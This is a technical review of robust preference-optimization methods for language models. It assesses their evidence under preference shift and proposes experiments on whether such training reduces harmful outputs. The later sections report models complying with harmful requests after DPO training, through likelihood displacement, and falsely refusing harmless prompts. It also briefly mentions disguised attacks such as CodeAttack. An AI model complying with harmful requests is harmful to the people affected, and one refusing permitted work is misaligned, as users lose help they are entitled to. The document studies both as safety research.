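Sahu and Wells repeated the test with the same training mix, 40 batches of 64 freshly generated pairs, and 64 held-out prompts. DPO declined again, and so did REBEL, the method DRO-REBEL builds on. WDPO and KLDPO were modestly better than DPO, and the Wasserstein and KL versions of DRO-REBEL were better still. The chi-squared version was the most stable.

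The curves for the simple mix contain less information than they seem to, because each is a straight line determined by its two endpoints. If a policy's texts have an average anger score of A and an average fear score of F, their average mixed reward is αA + (1 − α)F, which is linear in α. A level line means only that the policy's texts express anger and fear about equally.

Suppose DPO reaches F = 0.7 and A = 0.1, while a robust policy scores 0.4 on both. The robust policy then scores 0.40 at every α, while DPO scores 0.64 at the training mix, 0.40 at α = 0.5, and 0.10 at α = 1. A policy that barely changed during training could also have a flat line, so the plot should include the reference policy.

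Sixty-four prompts is also a small sample for comparing similar curves. If the standard deviation of scores across prompts is 0.3, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.05.

The shift is milder than a change from fear to anger suggests. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives a perfect response only a 73% chance of beating the worst possible one. Sahu and Wells drew labels at random with these probabilities, so on average at least 27% of the labels contradict the mixed reward. Their experiment therefore also tests how well the methods tolerate noisy labels.

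The next table compares a purely angry text with a purely fearful one, the pair for which the change matters most. At the training mix, the judge prefers the angry text 31% of the time.

| α at test | Angry text preferred | Total variation from training | KL divergence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
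| 1 | 73% | 0.42 | 0.37 |

No other pair has a larger divergence, so a KL radius of 0.37 around the population distribution contains every label shift in the table. By the small-radius approximation, KLDPO reaches that radius when τ is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the losses. But the worst-case loss covers preference pairs like those in the training data, while these experiments measure the reward of newly generated text. A ball that contains the shift therefore gives no guarantee for that reward.

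### Unseen objectives and human judges

For Llama-3.2-1B, Xu and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2, an instruction dataset, and labeled them with an equal mix of two ArmoRM scores. They repeated this with three different pairs of scores. They then tested on five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty, and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five, regardless of which pair was used for labeling.

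For one mix, correctness and helpfulness were objectives in both training and testing. A robust method should normally do slightly worse than DPO on the objectives it trained on, but KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on these too. Either DPO was poorly tuned or the robust methods reduced overfitting, and the same cause could explain their lead on unseen objectives. Coherence, correctness and helpfulness also tend to rise together, so a generally better model will score higher on all of them.

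In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues trained at α = 0.5 and tested at seven values from 0 to 1. With honesty and complexity as the two rewards, WDPO and KLDPO clearly beat DPO at both ends of the range. With helpfulness and coherence, WDPO held up especially well. This is better evidence of robustness because the test values lie on both sides of the training value.

Sahu and Wells ran a similar test on 128 prompts with five objectives, three of them unseen in training. Scores for DPO and REBEL dropped on the unseen objectives, WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the DRO-REBEL versions did best. Both groups present their results as radar charts, whose area grows roughly with the square of the scores, so differences look larger than they are.

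Sahu and Wells also tested a shift from a reward model's preferences to human preferences. They trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts with labels from ArmoRM, then tested them on HH, which has human labels. The table shows the percentage of HH pairs with a positive margin. This is ranking accuracy, although the paper calls it a win rate.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
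| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| DRO-REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| DRO-REBEL, KL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| DRO-REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

The methods rank in the same order at both sizes, which is encouraging. But KLDPO leads DPO by 2.0 and 2.5 points, about the size of the combined error if the methods' errors are independent. The chi-squared version leads ordinary REBEL somewhat more clearly, by 3.5 and 3.0 points. The errors are about what sampling a thousand test pairs would produce, so they may not include variation between training runs. Every method ranked the same pairs, so comparing the methods pair by pair would give a more precise result.

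### TPO under four shifts

Jian and Yang tested TPO on the same Emotion data, but they measured how accurately the policy ranks pairs. Each base model wrote eight continuations per prompt, and the texts with the highest and lowest mixed reward became a pair. They tested four shifts:

- **Groups:** the shares of six clusters change from 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% to equal shares.
- **Prompts:** a synonym replaces at most one word per prompt, chosen from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
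- **Preferences:** the weight on anger rises from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Combined:** all three changes happen together.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over three training runs.

| Test data | Qwen 0.5B, DPO | Qwen 0.5B, WDPO | Qwen 0.5B, TPO | Llama 1B, DPO | Llama 1B, WDPO | Llama 1B, TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
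| Prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Combined | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

WDPO behaves as a robust method should on Qwen. Its accuracy is 2.0 points lower than DPO's without a shift and 1.6 points higher under the combined shift, with a standard error of about 0.6. On Llama, its accuracy is 1.2 points lower than DPO's without a shift and 0.7 points lower under the combined shift, with a standard error of 0.9. A robust method had little to recover on Llama, because the combined shift lowered DPO's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

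TPO beats DPO in every row, but a higher score under shift doesn't by itself demonstrate robustness, because a method that is more accurate everywhere will also be more accurate under shift. Subtracting TPO's gain over DPO without a shift from its gain under shift separates robustness from general accuracy. Jian and Yang also tested models with 3 billion parameters, so this comparison can be made on four models.

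| Model | TPO's gain over DPO, no shift | Average gain under the four shifts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 1B | 1.8 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3B | 5.3 | 5.2 | −0.1 |

TPO reduces the loss of accuracy from the shift on the Qwen models, but on the Llama models it is only more accurate overall. Unequal tuning may explain part of this advantage, because Jian and Yang chose TPO's many settings on unshifted data, while plain DPO, with β and the learning rate fixed, had little left to tune.

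### Whether TPO's radii cover its test shifts

The shift to equal group shares is 0.32 in total variation distance, but the largest group radius in the search was 0.2, so the shift is outside the ambiguity set. Training still accounts for part of the shift, because a radius of 0.2 allows the smallest group to grow from 3% to 23%, more than its equal share of 17%.

The preference shift appears small if the test used the same pairs with new labels and the policy was equally accurate on all of them. Under these assumptions, changing a share q of the labels would lower accuracy from a to a − q(2a − 1). DPO's results then imply that about 5% of labels changed for Qwen and 2% for Llama. The shares would be higher if the policy was already less accurate on the pairs whose labels changed.

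However, TPO limits the label change on each pair separately, and reversing a label changes it by 1. The largest label radius in the search was again 0.2, so the ambiguity set excludes any shift that fully reverses even one label. For Qwen, a set with one budget shared across all labels could contain the shift at a radius of about 0.05.

For prompts, the largest radius allows a move of 0.14 in embedding space, which covers a synonym only if the two words' embeddings are that close. The search for the worst prompt may stop well before this limit. It took one gradient step with a step size of 0.001, so it reaches 0.14 only if the gradient's norm is about 141 or more. At the smallest radius, 0.0001, a norm of 14 is enough to reach the limit. If the norms are below 14, increasing the radius has no effect, which may be why accuracy leveled off quickly when Jian and Yang increased it.

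TPO's gains outside the set are still real, but the worst-case guarantee can't explain them. Smoother training or less overfitting could.

### Leaderboard scores and a weak baseline

For their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and paired the ones with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores. They evaluated the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six capability benchmarks. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 beat DPO by 13 points on IFEval and 19 on MATH but scored 8 points lower on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning.

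The gain in mathematics came mostly from algebra (0.04 to 0.44) and prealgebra (0.05 to 0.41). The loss on MuSR came mostly from puzzles about locating objects (0.40 to 0.26) and assigning people to teams (0.35 to 0.28).

These benchmarks don't measure preference shift. An algebra problem has the same answer no matter who judges it, and nobody has measured how far the leaderboard's tasks are from the training pairs. The scores are still useful because they show how much of its ability a model keeps during preference training.

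Before this training, the model scored 80.4 on IFEval according to Accenture's catalog page *llama 3.1 8b instruct*, and Epoch AI lists 23% for Llama 3.1-8B on the hardest level of MATH. Scoring methods differ, so only large gaps are meaningful. DPO seems to have destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability, while KLDPO seems to have preserved it. Neither method seems to have improved instruction following, and DPO's IFEval score fell from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four.

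Jian and Yang trained a DPO model at β = 0.1, with different data and a different learning rate, and it kept these abilities. Against that baseline, KLDPO's lead on IFEval disappears and its lead on MATH shrinks to 2.5 points. Most of the original gain therefore probably came from comparing KLDPO with a DPO model that training had damaged.

WDPO's leaderboard results are weaker. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues found that it raised IFEval from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered MATH from 0.08 to 0.06. When Jian and Yang trained several methods on the same UltraFeedback data with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, WDPO averaged 28.0 over the six benchmarks, compared with 28.3 for DPO, 28.8 for TPO and 29.0 for Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO scored highest even though it had been the least accurate of these methods under shift on the same base model.

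In the abstract of their conference paper, Xu and colleagues credit WDPO and KLDPO with "substantially improving the alignment" under preference shift. The Emotion and ArmoRM experiments give some support for this claim, but the leaderboard scores don't test it. The Emotion experiments also don't show which β works best for DPO, because Xu and colleagues, Sahu and Wells, and Jian and Yang all fixed it at 0.1. A larger β might flatten DPO's curve without the use of a robust loss function. The leaderboard tables report a single score for each setting, with no measure of how much it varies between runs.

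### A test protocol

1. **Build the shift one factor at a time.** To change the judges, relabel the same held-out pairs. Selecting new best and worst responses under the new reward would change the response pairs too. To change group shares, resample or reweight held-out pairs within each group. Test combinations only after the separate shifts.

2. **Measure the shift in the same units as the radius.** For groups, compute the divergence between the old and new shares. For labels, estimate each preference probability before and after the shift, and record both the average change and the largest. For prompts, match old prompts with new ones and measure the distance under the method's own ground metric. If the shift is outside the ambiguity set, report that with the results.

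3. **Plot performance against the size of the shift.** Use at least five sizes, from zero to well beyond the radius, and shift in more than one direction. Put the measured distance on the horizontal axis, because equal steps in α are not equal steps in KL divergence. For a simple mix of two rewards, also report each reward separately, since those two numbers determine the whole line.

4. **Include the right controls.** The plot needs the reference policy, DPO at its best β and stopping point, and DPO trained on shifted data. The last of these shows how much improvement is possible. If ordinary DPO scores 80% under shift, the robust method 84% and DPO trained on shifted data 90%, the robust method has closed 40% of the gap. Give each method a similar number of tuning runs.

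5. **Report the cost without a shift.** Give accuracy on the original mix next to accuracy under shift, and the difference between the two gains, as in the table for TPO. Capability benchmarks belong here, with scores for the model before preference training.

6. **Run enough seeds.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ, one needs about 16s²/Δ² runs per method, where s is the standard deviation between runs. DPO's standard deviation under the combined shift was 0.9 points on Qwen, so detecting a difference of one point would take about 13 runs. Three runs can reliably detect only differences of about two points or more.

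7. **Confirm the result with people from the target population.** Show them responses from the robust model and the best DPO model in random order, without naming the models. The prompts should be ones they would really use. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 800 independent comparisons, and more if each person judges many pairs. Also ask these people to relabel a few hundred training pairs. After allowing for ordinary inconsistency, their disagreement with the recorded labels gives an estimate of the real preference shift, which may be much smaller or larger than the simulated one. If they prefer the DPO model although the reward model favored the robust one, their judgments should decide the matter.

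## Whether robustness to data shift reduces harmful generations

Robust DPO lowers a worst-case loss on preference pairs, which is different from lowering how often the model helps someone do harm. It can reduce harmful responses only if the ambiguity set covers the harmful cases and the worst-case distribution puts weight on them. Training must then make the policy rank safe responses above harmful ones, and the better ranking must change what the policy writes.

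In a brief search, we found no study that samples responses from a distributionally robust DPO model and counts the harmful ones, or counts refusals of harmless requests. Jian and Yang describe preference shift as a challenge for safe deployment, but their experiments measure preference accuracy, resistance to reversed labels and benchmark scores. Sahu and Wells mention safety as one of ArmoRM's objectives, but it isn't among the five scores they report. Wu and colleagues sampled responses to HH prompts when testing Dr. DPO, but GPT-4 judged only which response was better overall. The nearest evidence is about how models rank given responses.

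### Harmful requests in the data

Suppose 1% of the training pairs concern harmful requests, and the share of such requests rises to 10% in deployment. A KL radius of about 0.14 is enough to cover this shift. If the model complies with 5% of harmful requests, harmful responses will rise from 0.05% to 0.5% of all responses however the developer trained it, so robust training reduces harmful responses only if it lowers the compliance rate.

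Reweighting preference pairs can't add harmful requests to a dataset that has none. A Wasserstein ball could in principle include distributions that contain them, but attackers often disguise a request in ways that put it far from the original under any of the usual metrics. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that ordinary DPO on pairs of safe and harmful responses made a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model less vulnerable to most attacks, but didn't help against CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task.

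The choice of training data can matter more than the radius. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with and without HH, a dataset that includes comparisons about harmlessness. In one test, they measured how often each model scored an answer above a refusal on the safe half of XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The standard model trained with HH did so 81.6% of the time, and two standard models trained without it did so 86.0% and 87.2% of the time. Training on HH probably made the model favor refusals more often. No radius of 0.2 or less changed this rate by more than 2.4 percentage points.

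### Which pairs gain weight

KL weights depend on a pair's loss, not its topic. Suppose 1% of the pairs in a dataset concern safety, 9% are close calls about style and 90% are ordinary. If the style pairs have a loss of 0.7, about the same as guessing, and the ordinary pairs have a loss of 0.4, the style pairs get about 15% of the weight at τ = 0.5. The safety pairs get 4.4% if their loss is 1.2, but 0.8% if their loss is 0.3, which is less than the 1% they get under ordinary DPO.

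The loss on safety pairs will probably be low, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first few words and most judges agree on which is better, so the policy can learn the distinction quickly. Judges disagree more about style. If they split 60–40, even a policy that matches their preferences exactly has an average loss of 0.67, so the worst-case distribution will keep giving these pairs extra weight.

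The opposing argument is that safety pairs are a small group that conflicts with the rest of the data. Ordinary DPO mostly minimizes the loss on the other 99% of pairs, many of which reward a full and direct answer. The policy then generalizes this behavior to harmful requests, and the loss on the safety pairs stays high. Reweighting corrects this by giving those pairs more weight. DRO over groups was designed for this situation, which seems most likely when the safety pairs are few but correctly labeled. We found no measurements of which kinds of pairs have the highest loss in real preference data, so we wouldn't assume either account.

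Reweighting can also favor compliance, because KLDPO gives extra weight to minority labels. If 90% of labels on borderline requests prefer a refusal, the extra weight goes to the 10% that prefer an answer, and the model would learn less of the annotators' caution. Pairs from a helpfulness dataset that prefer compliance with a dangerous request could gain weight for the same reason.

A developer who knows which preference pairs concern safety can avoid this uncertainty by multiplying the loss on those pairs by a constant, or by treating them as a group and setting a separate limit on how much the group's share can grow.

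### Safety rankings

RewardBench's safety category tests whether a model ranks refusals above harmful answers and ranks answers above refusals when the request is harmless. HHH Alignment contains comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives Mandal and colleagues' results on both, in percent, with standard errors where they report them.

| Radius | Gemma reward model, safety | Mistral reward model, safety | Gemma PPO, safety | Gemma DPO, HHH | Mistral DPO, HHH |
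|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.1 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 87.4 | 39.3 | 68.9 ± 0.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.2 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 86.9 | 40.0 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 83.4 | 39.1 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 80.6 |
| 0.6 | 58.2 ± 5.6 | 80.7 | 38.5 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 80.1 |
| 0.8 | 56.5 ± 5.7 | 76.9 | 40.0 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 79.6 |
| 1.0 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 76.6 | 41.2 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 70.8 |

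Small radii left the reward models' safety scores unchanged, and large ones lowered them. The fall to 48.2% was probably caused by Gemma's unstable training at large radii rather than a specific loss of safety. The PPO scores barely changed at any radius.

The HHH scores for DPO are more encouraging, but the test is small. All the single-run percentages are consistent with a test set of 216 pairs, which would make Gemma's improvement at ρ = 0.8 three pairs and Mistral's at ρ = 0.4 eleven pairs. At ρ = 1, both models did 4.7 points worse than with standard DPO. Mandal and colleagues don't report the harmlessness comparisons separately, so even Mistral's gain might be in helpfulness or honesty.

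Robust DPO was also tested on RewardBench after training on 20,000 preference pairs. No standard errors are reported for these runs, but the separate results for each part of the safety category are more informative than an average.

| Test prompts | Better response | Standard DPO | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 36.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
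| XSTest, unsafe | Refusal | 33.1 | 35.1 | 39.0 | 50.6 |
| XSTest, safe | Answer | 72.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.6 | 15.4 |

At ρ = 1, the policy did better on both halves of XSTest, so a general preference for refusals can't explain the improvement. However, it scored 50.6% on the unsafe half, which is no better than guessing, and on dangerous requests it almost always gave the harmful text a higher probability than the refusal.

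Sahu and Wells's test on HH also measures ranking. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the chi-squared version of DRO-REBEL had a negative margin on 20.8% of pairs, compared with 25.6% for DPO. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 19.7% and 23.7%.

A positive margin means only that training raised the probability of the safe response relative to the harmful one. The harmful response may still be far more likely. The scores also combine helpfulness and harmlessness. If a quarter of the test pairs concerned harmlessness, overall accuracy could rise by 5 points even if accuracy on those pairs fell by 4, provided accuracy on the rest rose by 8.

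The training data is also in some doubt. The main text describes HH as entirely held out, but an appendix says the pairs outside the test set form the training set. If the appendix is right, the experiment doesn't test a shift to a new dataset.

### How the loss can fall while harm rises

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured refusals directly in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Before preference training, Gemma-2B-it refused 80.5% of unsafe prompts. Mandal and colleagues started from the same model, but their Gemma policies ranked refusals first on only about 6% of dangerous requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the prompts differ and Mandal and colleagues tested the model after further training. But a model can refuse in its own words and still give someone else's refusal a very low probability, so a poor ranking score doesn't imply frequent compliance.

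A good score doesn't imply safety either. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO to refuse the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, and the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-it and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They call the cause likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Because DPO trains only the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, both can lose probability to responses outside the pair.

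A preference dataset might contain two refusals of the same harmful request, one of which the judge preferred for its wording. If the reference policy gives the preferred refusal a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.4, it complies the remaining 10% of the time. If training lowers those probabilities to 0.25 and 0.002, the model complies about 75% of the time. Yet the log-ratio gap rises from 0 to 4.6, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.489, and every measure of ranking improves.

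This can happen even in the simplest setting, where Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The displacement is harmless if the probability goes to another way of saying no, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to a response with the opposite meaning.

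Their theory traces displacement to the model's internal representations. If two responses have similar representations, lowering the probability of one also tends to lower that of the other. Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

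The first term approximates how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. The second approximates how much training on the preferred response raises its probability. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred response.

The theory covers any convex, differentiable loss on the difference between two log-probabilities, including DPO and REBEL. Worst-case weights change how much each pair counts, but the update on each pair still pushes the same two responses apart. Label-robust methods limit the margin, but usually at a level too high to help. With a label radius of 0.05 and β = 0.1, TPO's target gap is 29 nats, while a gap of 4.6 nats was enough to make the model comply in the example above.

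Reweighting could make displacement worse. When two responses have similar embeddings, an update changes their probabilities in similar ways, so the gap between them grows slowly and the loss stays high. KLDPO would then give extra weight to the pairs that cause the most displacement. This is a prediction from the formulas, and we found no experiment that tests it.

Later work supports this concern. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites analyses finding that DPO depends heavily on the starting model and mainly lowers the probability of the rejected response. It proposes a two-level training procedure as a remedy. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that Tulu 3, an openly documented language model, was easier to attack after its DPO stage than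 before it. But DPO improved resistance to most attacks in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, so its effect must depend on the preference pairs and the starting model.

### An experiment to settle the question

The base model should be an instruction-tuned model that already refuses most harmful requests, so that its refusal rate can move in either direction. The training set would contain 40,000 pairs, of which 800 (2%) concern safety. Half of the safety pairs would have harmful requests, with refusal preferred, and the rest would have requests that only sound harmful, with the answer preferred. Five judges should check the labels on all the safety pairs, since wrong labels would make the result hard to interpret. A second version would replace the safety pairs with ordinary ones, to test whether robustness helps when the data contain no harmful cases.

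Training should prepare for a rise in the share of safety pairs from 2% to 20%. Covering this shift requires an uncertainty set with a radius of 0.30 under KL divergence, 0.18 under total variation or 1.65 under chi-squared divergence. Batches should hold about 512 pairs, because at a 2% share, 8% of batches of 128 would contain no safety pairs.

The main comparison is between KLDPO at a fixed radius and ordinary DPO, each at several values of β and with the same number of tuning runs. The reference policy belongs in the results too. Four further controls would help to explain any difference:

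- DPO with fixed weights, multiplying the loss on safety pairs by 10 and on all others by 0.82. This gives the safety pairs 20% of the weight without any worst case.
- DPO with shuffled weights, which takes the weights KLDPO would compute for each batch and assigns them to the pairs at random. If this works as well as KLDPO, the benefit comes from uneven weights and has nothing to do with hard pairs.
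- A version with groups, in which only the share of safety pairs can change, by up to 0.18.
- KLDPO and DPO after removing the 5% of pairs with the highest CHES scores.

The primary outcome is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, judged from sampled responses. The requests should be new, and some should be reworded or disguised. Detecting a drop from 10% to 7% with 80% power takes about 1,350 independent requests per method. Training each method five times would show whether the difference between methods exceeds the variation between runs.

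False refusals should be measured as carefully as harmful generations, because a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a method for selecting safety data, for example, measures false refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, counting a partial refusal as half, and uses the MMLU knowledge test to check for lost ability. A larger set of safe prompts would give a more precise rate. People who don't know which model wrote a response should recheck several hundred of the automatic judge's verdicts.

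During training, researchers should record the safety pairs' share of the weight, the ranking accuracy on held-out safety pairs, and the log-probability of the preferred responses. If robust training doesn't reduce harmful generations, these measurements help to find which step failed.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The safety pairs' share of the weight stays near 2% | The worst case emphasizes other pairs, perhaps about style |
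| Their weight rises, but held-out ranking accuracy doesn't | The safety pairs conflict with the rest of the data or generalize poorly |
| Ranking accuracy rises, preferred responses become less likely, and compliance doesn't fall | Likelihood displacement |
| Compliance falls, but false refusals rise | The model refuses more of everything |
| KLDPO reduces compliance, but fixed weights do just as well | The extra weight on safety pairs helps, and the worst case is unnecessary |
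| KLDPO reduces compliance more than every control, at the same rate of false refusals | Robustness to data shift reduces harmful generations in this setting |
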